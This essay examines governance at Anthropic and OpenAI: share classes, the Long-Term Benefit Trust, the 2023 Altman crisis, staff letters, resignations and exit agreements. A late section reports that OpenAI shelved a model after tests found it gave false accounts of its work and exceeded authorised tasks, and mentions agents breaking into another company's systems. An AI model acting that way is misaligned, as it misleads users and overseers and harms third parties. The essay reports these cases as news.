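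Anthropic justifies the arrangement in its prospectus by calling the seven "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", according to *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times. The report contrasts this with SpaceX, whose listing concentrated power in Elon Musk alone. A safety-minded shareholder who trusts the founders may be glad that Amazon, hedge funds and index funds can't outvote them.

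But the same protection also lets a company ignore good advice. Reuters gives the example of Meta, where Mark Zuckerberg controls the votes. For years, Meta resisted activist shareholders' attempts to raise children's safety at its annual meetings. In August 2026 it agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about it.

### What can the Long-Term Benefit Trust do?

The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a body of up to five people who are meant to have no financial interest in Anthropic. It owns the single Class T share. In 2023 it chose one of Anthropic's five directors, and its powers were due to grow. Zinner reports that since February 2026 it has had the right to elect four of the seven directors. The general vote, which the founders control, elects the other three.

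One of the trust's four seats needs an additional approval. Without that seat, the trust would have chosen only three of the seven directors, who would need another director's vote for a majority.

The trust doesn't run the company, and it can't directly dismiss the chief executive. An Anthropic spokesperson told TheWrap in 2023, for *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*, that the trust could not remove any employee. But the board appoints the chief executive, so trustees who wanted to replace Dario Amodei could first replace directors until four of them agreed.

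OpenAI's experience suggests how hard the second step would be. Its nonprofit board had the formal power it needed when it dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, but he was back within five days, after Microsoft, venture capitalists and OpenAI's own shareholding staff pressed for his return, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes*. That weekend, Anthropic's investors and customers asked its general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same could happen there, and he said no. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who had talked to Anthropic while it was designing the trust, told TheWrap she thought it could happen at Anthropic too.

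Israel's answer was good news for investors, but less obviously so for someone who wants a body that could stop a reckless chief executive. A trust that can never cause a crisis probably also can't overrule management when the two seriously disagree.

The trustees choose new trustees by majority vote, after giving notice to the board's nominating committee. Each serves a one-year term and can be reappointed without limit. Neil "Buddy" Shah, whose background is in global health, chairs the trust. Anthropic has announced the appointment of Ben Bernanke, the former head of the Federal Reserve. Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank, joined in 2025, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, joined in January 2026. One of the five seats was vacant when Anthropic filed its final prospectus.

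The trust is known to have appointed directors, including Jay Kreps, who runs the data company Confluent, in 2024; Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, in 2025; and Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug maker Novartis, in April 2026. There is no public record of the trust removing a director or opposing a management decision.

The trustees are not allowed to have a financial interest in Anthropic, but the directors they choose do have one. According to Financial Express, Narasimhan has 176,050 shares, worth about $14.6 million at the offer price. Hastings has 9,410, worth about $780,000, and a donor-advised fund he set up expressed interest in buying up to $300 million more. $780,000 is trivial for someone as wealthy as Hastings, and the fund's gains would go to charity. Even so, the people who make the actual decisions about Anthropic gain when its share price rises, and the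 disinterested trustees are one step removed from those decisions.

### Who can overrule the trust?

Before the listing, Anthropic's investors could end the trust if a large enough majority agreed. A paper described in Fortune (2026) identifies this power as the key difference between Anthropic and OpenAI, and concludes that Anthropic's model is better.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviewed Anthropic's prospectus in his newsletter, thezvi, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. The employees' part of that power comes from Class E votes. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic allots these votes almost entirely in proportion to the shares that employees have pledged to charity, and that the votes expire when the Class F share does.

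Suppose two engineers have 100,000 shares each, and one pledges half of hers while the other pledges none. If each pledged share brings one vote, she gets 50,000 votes on these limited matters and he gets none. An employee who treats the shares purely as personal wealth therefore has little or no say. Early employees can still get more votes than recent ones because they have far more shares to pledge.

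If half of the general vote were enough to overrule the trust, the founders could already do so through Class F, without the employees' votes. Mowshowitz's account therefore implies either a higher threshold or a separate vote among employees. Libnanews mentions that the Class T share has its own conditions for amendment but does not list them.

The trustees are supposed to gain nothing from Anthropic's success, whereas each founder had a stake worth about $30 billion at the price of 4 December. The employees with the most Class E votes have presumably also kept many shares for themselves. Even after giving away the 80% they have pledged, each founder would keep about $6 billion that depends on the share price. If these founders and employees disagreed with the trustees about whether to delay a profitable model, the side with money at stake could win.

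Once the founders had gone, the Class F and Class E shares would both expire, and the trust would still choose most of the board. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic from then on. The trust may therefore have the most power long after the company has made its most important decisions about AI.

### The dispute over the trust

Anthropic's lawyers, who designed and drafted the trust and so were not neutral, argued for it in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023). They write that the founders expected AI to become immensely powerful and saw that companies developing it did not yet face limits. A board that answers only to shareholders would find it hard to give up profits to benefit people who own no shares, but a trustee with no shares loses nothing by choosing directors who would give them up.

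The trust can also influence the company without using its powers. Directors know who appointed them and who could remove them, and they may refuse something risky because they expect the trustees to ask about it. Outsiders would not see this, so the lack of a public clash is only weak evidence that the trust has no influence.

AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, written in 2024, replied that Anthropic's stockholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish the trust, under terms that Anthropic had not published. Anthropic had not shown that the trust could do anything its stockholders disliked. Critics especially worried that Amazon and Google might assemble the necessary majority. Anthropic has since published its charter, and its new share classes address part of the criticism, since Amazon and Google hold Class N shares. The founders and employees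 now hold the power that critics feared the investors would have, which is reassuring only to people who trust them more than the investors.

Critics also object to the choice of trustees and directors. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports the criticism that at least one director appointed by the trust has shown no visible concern about extreme risks from AI. Mowshowitz writes that the trust looks like a body for good governance rather than AI safety.

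The appointments fit that description fairly well. Paul Christiano, one of the best-known alignment researchers, was a trustee in 2023 and left in 2024. Shah, Bernanke, Fontaine, Cuéllar, Kreps, Hastings and Narasimhan all made their names in other fields. Anthropic would answer that it never promised a board of alignment researchers. It says it wants trustees with expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. Narasimhan, who runs a drug company, has spent years deciding whether products are safe enough to sell. He also sits on the board's safety and risk committee with Christopher Liddell, a former White House official.

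That's a reasonable defence of any one appointment. It is weaker for the group as a whole, because directors with no background in AI safety will depend on Anthropic's staff, most of whom own shares, to tell them how dangerous a model is.

Anthropic's founders also have a say in choosing directors. Nasdaq normally requires the committee that nominates directors to be independent of management. Anthropic is exempt because the trust's power over the board makes it a "controlled company", and it has used the exemption to put its president and co-founder, Daniela Amodei, on that committee.

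### What does public benefit status require?

Anthropic is a *public benefit corporation*, and so is OpenAI's operating company. These are for-profit companies whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' financial interests. Anthropic's stated purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. Its directors must also consider the people its conduct affects.

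Delaware law, which governs both companies, requires directors to balance these interests but gives little guidance on how. A court will generally accept their decision if they informed themselves, had no conflict of interest and reached a conclusion that a person of sound judgement could approve. This protects directors if shareholders sue over profits lost by delaying a model for safety. It would usually also protect directors who released the model, as long as they had considered the risks.

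Shareholders can sue to enforce the balance, but other people whom the company harms can't. The shareholders who sue must together own at least 2% of the shares or, at a listed company, shares worth at least $2 million, whichever is less. At the 4 December price, $2 million was about 15,900 Anthropic shares. A few employees could reach that by pooling their holdings, and a safety-minded investor could buy that many. The right to sue is one of the few formal powers that a small shareholder has at Anthropic. Threatening to sue is probably more useful than suing, because the directors have so much discretion.

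Anthropic warns investors that its public purpose may lead it to delay or abandon opportunities, and that this "may negatively impact the value of our Class A common stock". Companies include such warnings in a prospectus partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so this one is a poor guide to how often Anthropic will do so. In June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors might pay less for the shares because of the company's public-benefit status. If they did, the effect was too small to stop the largest public offering on record. Buyers either accepted the risk of losing profits to the mission or didn't think it very likely.

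### The foundation that controls OpenAI

OpenAI began as a nonprofit and put its business into a subsidiary that the nonprofit controlled. Investors disliked that control, and OpenAI's leaders later planned to end it. They dropped the plan in May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it has its headquarters. These officials supervise charities and can go to court if a charity improperly gives up its assets or purpose.

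OpenAI restructured in October 2025. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and received about 26% of the new public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group. Microsoft had about 27%, and staff and other investors had the rest. At the $500 billion valuation OpenAI used at the time, the foundation's shares were worth about $130 billion. The foundation also got a *warrant*, a right to receive more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold after fifteen years.

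OpenAI has raised more money since then, which will have reduced the foundation's 26% stake unless it also bought new shares. For example, if a company issues one new share for every five existing ones, a 26% stake falls to about 21.7%.

The foundation has a right, separate from its shares, to appoint and remove the directors of OpenAI Group, so dilution doesn't weaken its control. In this respect, its control of the board is stronger than that of Anthropic's trust, which appoints four of seven directors. OpenAI's other shareholders, even one as large as Microsoft, don't elect any directors.

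The attorneys general agreed not to oppose the restructuring on several conditions:

- On questions of safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, and must leave shareholders' financial interests out of account.
- The foundation keeps a Safety and Security Committee, which can require changes to a model or halt its release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.
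- The chair of that committee sits on the foundation's board but not on the company's, where he may attend meetings as an observer. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, had the post at the time of the restructuring.
- Within a year, the foundation must have at least two directors, including the committee's chair, who don't also sit on the company's board.
- OpenAI must tell the attorneys general in advance about significant changes to its governance.

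As written, OpenAI's rule for safety decisions is stricter than Anthropic's public benefit duty, because OpenAI's directors must set profit aside while Anthropic's weigh it against safety. But the restructuring left almost the same people, including Altman, on both of OpenAI's boards. Directors who have approved a release as the company's board can hardly review it independently as the foundation's board. Two directors who sit on only one board aren't a majority, so the safety committee's power to halt a release is the more useful safeguard.

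The conditions could also change. One critic told Fortune that if OpenAI's structure made it hard to go public at a reasonable valuation, he would not be surprised to see the company go back to the attorneys general to get the agreement modified.

Owning shares therefore gives a safety-minded investor little influence over OpenAI. People can also try to influence the company without owning shares. In 2025, nonprofits, former employees and academics wrote to the attorneys general asking them to keep the nonprofit in control. OpenAI reversed its plan to end that control soon afterwards, though the letters were only one of several influences.

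### Does owning shares give the foundation a reason to favour growth?

The foundation's grants depend on the value of the company it is supposed to restrain. At the 2025 valuation, a 10% fall in OpenAI's value would have cost the foundation $13 billion, about half of the $25 billion it had said it would spend on health and on making society more resilient to AI. The warrant pays out only if the company becomes far more valuable. A foundation in this position might hesitate to halt an important release, and might sincerely believe it was protecting its charitable work.

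For comparison, a foundation controls about three-quarters of the votes at Novo Nordisk, the Danish drug maker, while owning a little over a quarter of its shares. In October 2025, after the company had lost ground to a rival and its share price had fallen steeply, the foundation pressed for a faster overhaul of the board, and the chairman and six other directors left. The foundation may have been right about the business, but it clearly acted as an owner with an interest in commercial success.

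Defenders of OpenAI's arrangement can reply that a shareholder who blocks a safety measure gets richer, while the foundation's directors only get more money to give away. The foundation also exists to benefit humanity, so it should count harm to strangers in full, while an ordinary investor might barely count it.

The clean-up example in Broccardo and colleagues' model can be applied to a safety measure that costs an AI company $10 billion and spares the world $30 billion of harm. A foundation that owns 26% of the company would lose $2.6 billion. If it values a dollar of its own grants the same as a dollar of anyone else's welfare, it should still support the measure.

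Now suppose the foundation believes each dollar it gives away does ten dollars' worth of good. It would then count its own $2.6 billion loss as a $26 billion loss to the world. That is more than the net benefit of the measure's other effects, which is $22.6 billion (the $30 billion of harm avoided minus the $7.4 billion that other shareholders lose). The foundation would therefore oppose the measure for entirely charitable reasons, and the more good it thinks its grants do, the more harm it will accept to fund them.

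The condition set by the attorneys general doesn't clearly rule this out. It requires the company's directors to consider only the mission when they make decisions about safety, but a director could argue that the foundation's grants also serve the mission. Anthropic's founders and the employees with Class E votes could reason the same way about the causes they have pledged their shares to. The trustees of the Long-Term Benefit Trust are in a better position, because the trust's share carries no claim on profits and they have no grants to protect.

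## Do employees use their position for safety or for growth?

Employees have few votes at Anthropic and none that matter at OpenAI, but they can influence a company in ways that most shareholders can't. Much of this influence comes from running the tests that show what a new model can do, advising on whether to release it, and choosing how hard to push when a result worries them. Experienced AI researchers are also hard to replace, so a company has to take notice if enough of them threaten to leave.

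Shares affect employees' incentives more than their power over the company. When nearly everyone at a company owns shares, they all gain from things like a popular product or a chance to sell at a high price. This makes some demands harder to organise around than others, because anyone who campaigns to delay a profitable model is asking colleagues to lose money.

### The dismissal of Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023, four directors of OpenAI dismissed Altman as chief executive. Three of them, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, were independent and, according to OpenAI's description of its structure at the time, held no equity in the company. The fourth, OpenAI's chief scientist and co-founder Ilya Sutskever, held a large amount of equity.

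The independent directors had asked Sutskever for evidence about Altman. In sworn testimony from October 2025, reproduced in the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, he said he had sent them a 52-page memo. In it, he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. Sutskever thought Altman should be dismissed.

By the end of the following Monday, 747 of OpenAI's 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to quit and join Microsoft unless the directors resigned and reinstated Altman, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). PYMNTS reported that the signers said Microsoft had promised them all jobs. Altman returned within five days of his dismissal. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, and D'Angelo stayed.

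Many employees had been expecting to make a lot of money within weeks by selling shares to investors led by Thrive Capital, a venture capital firm, in a tender offer that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. Fortune (2023) reported that the investors had not yet paid, and that the deal was "as good as dead" without Altman. Thrive went ahead with its plans, assuming it could get him back, according to South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits*. The Fortune writer also understood that a venture capital firm had helped draft the staff letter. If so, investors with money at stake helped organise what looked like a spontaneous revolt, but the claim rests on one journalist's unnamed sources.

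If the signers had carried out their threat to leave, their own shares would have lost most of their value, since OpenAI would be worth very little without its staff. So the threat made financial sense only if it was likely to work. DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip* (2023) cites a Business Insider report that many staff didn't want to work at Microsoft, partly because they might lose money.

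The financial explanation is good but incomplete. One signature among 747 hardly changed the odds of Altman's return, so an engineer who cared only about selling her shares could have left the signing to others. She had stronger personal reasons to sign, such as loyalty, anger at the board, or not wanting to be one of the 23 people who hadn't. OpenAI had also roughly doubled its staff during 2023, so many signers can't have had much vested equity to sell. Money may better explain why almost nobody organised against the letter.

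### Did they sign for the money?

The letter's signers gave a different reason. They wrote that they could not work with people who "lack competence, judgment and care for our mission and employees", according to *OpenAI staff threaten to quit in favor of Microsoft* by Vance, Ludlow and Savov. The board had explained itself badly. It announced that Altman had not been consistently candid but gave no examples. Later testimony suggests that the directors didn't have one simple example to give. Toner said they had acted on "a pattern of behavior" with "no one single cause", according to Newsday's account of the 2026 trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI.

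Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, testified at the same trial that he "never got clarity" about the board's reasons, and called the dismissal "amateur city", according to *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*. If OpenAI's largest backer couldn't find out what Altman had done, a junior engineer had little chance of finding out. Sutskever similarly said in his deposition that the board had rushed the process because it was inexperienced.

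Employees may also have heard Altman's side first. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), McCauley testified that directors received reports that Altman and Greg Brockman were phoning employees and telling them "There's been an evil coup."

But people who distrusted Altman signed too. Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, signed the letter even though she had supplied most or all of the screenshots in Sutskever's memo. In 2026 she testified that Altman had been "creating chaos" and had at times deceived her, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). Her signature can't have meant that she thought the accusations were baseless.

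Sutskever himself signed the letter three days after voting to dismiss Altman. He has said he did so because he didn't want OpenAI to be destroyed. When a lawyer asked in the deposition whether he had worried that weekend about losing his equity, he answered, "I was not concerned." His lawyer then told him not to say what the equity had been worth. In May 2026 he told the court that his stake was worth about $7 billion, Reuters (2026) reported.

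A denial from someone with that much money involved doesn't prove much. But Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports that he had doubts about Altman's leadership for about a year. He owned a large stake throughout that time, and it didn't stop him from acting on those doubts. He changed his mind only when the company seemed about to collapse.

Employees' fear of collapse is very hard to separate from their concern about money, because a collapse would have wiped out the shares, the jobs and the research. That week, executives told the board that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman didn't return, and that this would be against its mission. Toner replied, as Sutskever remembers it, that letting the company be destroyed would be consistent with the mission. Sutskever said he could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but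 that these were not among them. Toner had no savings in OpenAI and no job there to lose, which made it easier for her to consider letting it be destroyed, and perhaps also easier to underestimate how much closing it would hurt other people.

The tender offer gave staff a strong reason to want Altman back, but nobody knows how many would have refused to sign without it, because their other reasons also favored his return and there was no similar group of employees without shares to compare them with. The crisis is also weaker evidence about safety than people often assume. The board never presented it as a choice between safety and growth, so staff didn't reject any particular safety measure by signing. Only 23 people didn't sign, so OpenAI's safety researchers almost certainly signed in large numbers.

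The crisis shows how much power staff have when they act together and another company is willing to hire them all. The independent directors lost even though they had no financial reason to give in.

### Asking every company to slow down

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", which thezvi reprints in full in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The employees wrote that the companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that progress might then become too fast for anyone to understand or control. They added that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

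akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, copied the list of signatories that day. It had 1,134 people on it, 267 of them anonymous. The table combines its counts with percentages that the AI researcher Andrew Trask worked out the same evening from staff numbers on LinkedIn.

| Employer | Signers at launch | Share of staff |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 3.3% |
| Google | 191 | 1.9% |
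| Meta | 62 | Not calculated |

The percentage for Google is too high because it divides signers from all of Google by a staff count that seems to cover only DeepMind.

Many of the signers were senior, including the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, Google's head of AI safety and alignment, and at least four of Anthropic's seven co-founders, among them Dario Amodei. Nicholas Joseph also signed. He leads pretraining at Anthropic, the stage that produces the base models behind Claude, so a slowdown would directly affect his work. Another signer, Joshua Achiam of OpenAI, had confirmed in court two months earlier that his equity was worth more than $10 million, according to The American Bazaar (2026).

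Most of the signers risked little, because employees rarely get into trouble for agreeing with their chief executive. Both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the statement, and Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Still, almost a quarter of the signers stayed anonymous, so presumably some of them saw a risk to their careers or privacy.

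The statement also put the signers' shares at much less risk than a demand that their own company stop would have. Suppose an employee owns shares worth $2 million and could ask for one of three things. The percentages are invented, but the order of the results doesn't depend much on them.

- Her company stops developing new models for six months while its rivals continue. Customers leave, the shares fall by 20%, and she loses $400,000.
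- All the leading companies stop for six months. Nobody takes her company's customers, the shares fall by 5%, and she loses $100,000.
- Governments prepare the means for all the companies to stop. If there is a one in ten chance that they ever use them, her expected loss is $10,000.

A collective slowdown could even make her richer, because the leading companies would spend less on racing one another and new competitors would find it harder to catch up. Signing therefore isn't good evidence that someone would accept a large financial loss for safety.

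Someone who cared only about safety could sensibly sign the statement, and so could a shareholder who cared only about profit, so a signature isn't evidence of either motive. If one company stops and its rivals carry on, dangerous AI may arrive only slightly later, and from a less careful developer. Saul Reynolds-Haertle of Anthropic wrote beside his signature, "We can't do this unless everyone does." Competition law also makes it risky for companies to agree among themselves to slow down, which is a good reason to ask a government for help.

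Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, objected that the statement was "softpedaling". He thought readers would take "emerging risks" to mean recent security incidents, while many signers meant the end of humanity. thezvi agrees that the wording is deliberately vague, but defends it as necessary to get so many important people to sign. The wording of the March 2023 open letter was not softened in this way, and no frontier company signed it.

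Anthropic's staff signed at about three times the rate of OpenAI's, although Anthropic was much closer to going public and many of its employees would soon be able to sell shares. If equity were the main influence on who signed, one would expect OpenAI's rate to be higher. But Anthropic has always attracted people who worry about AI, and its chief executive had signed, so the comparison can't show that equity had no effect.

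Staff have sometimes asked their own employers to turn down business. Hundreds of people at Google and OpenAI signed a letter urging both companies to refuse the Pentagon's demands to use their models for domestic mass surveillance and for killing people without human oversight, according to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*. A company that refuses could lose government contracts, so this is a somewhat harder request for a shareholder to make than "Pacing the Frontier", but still far easier than asking the company to stop building better models.

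### Leaving over safety

An employee who thinks a company is being reckless can resign. Sutskever and Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, six months after the crisis over Altman. They had jointly led its superalignment team, which worked on how to control AI systems much more capable than people. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Altman accepted that OpenAI had "a lot more to do", according to TIME. OpenAI broke up the team, and several other safety researchers left that year.

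Part of the dispute was about computing power. When OpenAI set up the team in July 2023, it promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to the work over four years. When he left, Leike said his team had sometimes struggled to get enough. Unnamed people told reporters at the time that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests and had never come close to providing the 20%.

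Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist, had about as much standing as an employee can have, and his shares were already worth a fortune. Neither got the team the computing power OpenAI had promised, though he had probably lost much of his influence by helping to dismiss Altman. His colleagues' equity may have made matters worse, because running a popular product on a chip does more for this year's share price than using it for safety research. But computing power was scarce, and product managers with launch dates would have fought for it even if nobody had owned any shares.

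Leike joined Anthropic within weeks of leaving OpenAI, and Sutskever founded another AI company and kept his stake in OpenAI. Moves like these may help the new employer's work on safety, but they leave fewer people at the old one to object. OpenAI's exit agreements at the time also threatened the vested equity of former staff who criticised the company, so the silence of others who left doesn't mean they were satisfied.

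Jacob Coxon gave up more when he resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and warned that AI could kill everyone. He left after four months, two months before his first shares would have vested. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*. He had made the same point six weeks earlier by signing "Pacing the Frontier", but resigning cost him far more. Coxon still has a financial interest in AI through his equity in OpenAI, where he worked before. He said he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to stay ahead of its rivals, but he worried that pressure to race would make it do so later.

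Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). He said this while still employed there, about two months before the listing. An employee with shares can evidently make a damaging statement about the company at a very sensitive time. This doesn't show that employees generally speak out, though, because colleagues who kept quiet to protect their shares would not have made the news.

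Some people have acted more directly against their own holdings. In April 2025, twelve former OpenAI employees filed a brief in Musk's lawsuit, arguing that the nonprofit should keep control of the company. One of them, Todor Markov, told Fortune (2025) that much of his life's savings was in OpenAI equity and that he stood to lose a lot if Musk won. By then he worked at Anthropic, so he may also have had something to gain if OpenAI struggled. He was probably sincere about expecting to lose money, but his stakes in two competing companies make his motives hard to judge.

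### Tests that can stop a release

Safety staff may have the most influence when a company uses their work to decide what to release. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. Internal tests had found that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor. It sometimes gave a false account of what it had done, and it went beyond the tasks users had authorised, according to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems and another signer of "Pacing the Frontier", said the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

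The decision had a commercial cost. Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn’t be trusted* reports that the model wrote better than the existing GPT-6 Astra and handled complex jobs better on its own. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* notes that OpenAI cancelled it a day before its annual developer conference. If employees' equity always led them to hide or play down bad results, these results would not have stopped the launch.

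But shelving the model may also have been good for OpenAI's value. Customers don't want software that lies to them about its work. OpenAI could keep selling GPT-6 Astra, and it hoped to reuse the new model's base. OpenAI's agents had broken into another company's systems that summer, a Senate subcommittee was about to hold a hearing on rogue AI agents, and Florida's attorney general was suing the company. Another incident could have cost OpenAI far more than delaying a product. OpenAI is the source for nearly everything known about the tests, and it has not said whether safety staff could have stopped the launch if senior managers had wanted to go ahead.

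A harder case for employees with shares would be a model that worked well for paying customers but endangered other people. GPT-6 Astra, the earlier model, was closer to that. In August 2026, OpenAI's internal evaluations could not rule out that it had "critical" cyberattack abilities, the company told Axios (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). OpenAI expanded its testing and paused internal work that didn't meet stricter security rules. It also added a "blocking alignment evaluation process", which a model must pass before staff can use it. It began releasing GPT-6 Astra the following month, with stronger protections against misuse. The tests changed how OpenAI released a valuable model and probably delayed it by some weeks, but did not prevent its release.

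## What do insiders learn, and can they tell anyone?

Outsiders know why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because OpenAI chose to explain it. Its safety staff had seen the test results earlier, but employment contracts normally bar staff from publishing such results. People who defend owning shares in an AI company, or working at one, often argue that it keeps the wider safety community informed. Whether it does depends on what each kind of insider sees and what they may do with that information.

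### What each position reveals

Contracts differ, but these are the usual arrangements at a private company:

| Position | What the person usually sees | Duty of confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Small shareholder | Notices of votes, sometimes yearly accounts | Often a clause in the share agreement |
| Investor with information rights | Accounts, budgets and a list of who owns what | A contract, which often allows use of the information only to monitor the investment |
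| Board observer | Board papers and discussions, except those the company withholds | A contract |
| Director | Nearly anything needed to supervise the company | A legal duty of loyalty to the company |
| Safety researcher | Test results and unreleased models in his or her own area | An employment contract and trade-secret law, both of which still apply after the person leaves |

Investors mostly get financial information. Someone who owns 5% of a start-up may know what it spends on chips but not whether its next model can help people make weapons. The company can usually withhold trade secrets from investors, and test results for an unreleased model could well qualify. Shareholders in a Delaware company can demand to inspect its records if they suspect wrongdoing, but they need some evidence first, and since 2025 the law has mostly limited them to formal documents such as board minutes.

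A director can ask for far more, but has to know what to ask for. Helen Toner said in 2024 that OpenAI's board learned about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter. Delaware courts have sometimes let directors share board information with the investment funds that appointed them. A funder who cares about safety could learn things this way, but would also have to keep them secret.

Safety researchers probably learn the most about what a model can do. Even they may not know about all of a company's work, because companies limit information about sensitive projects to the people working on them. A researcher who tests a model's ability to hack, for example, might not know how well the company protects the model from theft.

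### Does inside knowledge reach anyone else?

Inside knowledge helps the person who has it. An employee can choose more useful research or decide to quit, and an investor can refuse to join the next funding round. Everyone else benefits much less if the insider has to keep quiet.

Suppose 21 funders each have $10 million to spend on protecting the public from either AI-assisted hacking or engineered diseases. One of them owns part of an AI company and learns in confidence that its next model is unusually good at hacking. She can put her own $10 million toward defending against hacking, if her contract lets her use the information that way. If she could publish what she knows, she might persuade the others to do the same with their $200 million. They may notice that she has changed her plans and guess why, but they can't check the evidence.

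Beth Barnes worked at OpenAI before founding METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. In a reply to *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a 2024 forum post, she listed things that discourage criticism of AI companies. She put confidentiality agreements first, which rule out criticism based on anything the critic saw inside the company. She also mentioned informal pressure, such as a company becoming less willing to collaborate on research, and said many researchers want to be neutral experts rather than campaigners.

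Employees can get into trouble for sharing even material they consider harmless. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher on OpenAI's superalignment team, said the company fired him in April 2024 for showing three outside researchers a safety document from which he had removed anything sensitive. OpenAI said the concerns he raised did not lead to his departure.

Insiders can lawfully share general experience more easily than test results. In 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI the year before, co-wrote *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of how AI might develop. His years at OpenAI presumably improved his understanding of how research works there, and he could use that understanding without revealing secrets. Readers still had to judge his forecasts without seeing any confidential evidence that had shaped them.

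So the argument for working at or investing in a frontier AI company to gain information is fairly strong if the person will use it to decide what to work on, but weak if the aim is to inform the community around them. It is weakest for passive investors, who learn little about danger and have agreed to keep what they learn confidential.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign a *non-disparagement* agreement, a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. Signers also had to keep the agreement secret. OpenAI had used such agreements since at least 2017, according to *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*. The threat to equity came later, because staff had no equity while OpenAI was purely a nonprofit. A former employee who replied to the post said the threat applied only to people employed after 2019.

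The news site Vox revealed the terms on 17 May 2024, in a report that the programmer Simon Willison (2024) quotes. A departing employee who refused to sign, or who signed and later broke the promise, could lose all their vested equity, which was probably worth millions of dollars. Vested equity is pay for work already done, so taking it away was much harsher than withholding a leaving bonus.

Kokotajlo resigned in April 2024 because he no longer trusted OpenAI to behave responsibly as it approached human-level AI, and he refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) puts his equity at nearly $2 million, and it reportedly made up 85% of his family's wealth. By refusing, he kept the right to criticise OpenAI, but he still had to keep its secrets, as he had agreed to do when he worked there.

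Sam Altman replied publicly that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, and said that the provision was embarrassing and that he had not known about it, according to Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*. Gizmodo reported that Vox then obtained documents containing such terms, signed by Altman and other executives, and found that OpenAI had given some departing employees only a week to sign their exit papers. Altman may have signed without reading the clause, but it was his job to know what the company was threatening its staff with.

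OpenAI could also pressure departing employees without cancelling any shares. One former employee declined to sign and hired a lawyer. OpenAI then told him that people who didn't sign could not take part in future tender offers, according to Vox. For someone who needed the cash, exclusion from these sales would have been nearly as bad as losing the shares.

The company reversed course on 23 May, six days after the first report. It told former staff that it had not cancelled any vested equity and would not do so, whether or not they had signed, and Kokotajlo kept his. It also promised to remove the clause from its standard papers and release people who had already signed, NBC Los Angeles reported. The release did not cover mutual agreements, in which OpenAI had also promised not to criticise the other person. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024)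 describes the release as covering a majority of past employees.

It took longer to find out who could now speak. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* estimated that more than 500 people might have signed non-disparagement agreements. By about the start of June, five of them had publicly reported being released. One former employee thought the release email still required them to keep the agreement's existence secret, so they asked OpenAI for permission before mentioning it.

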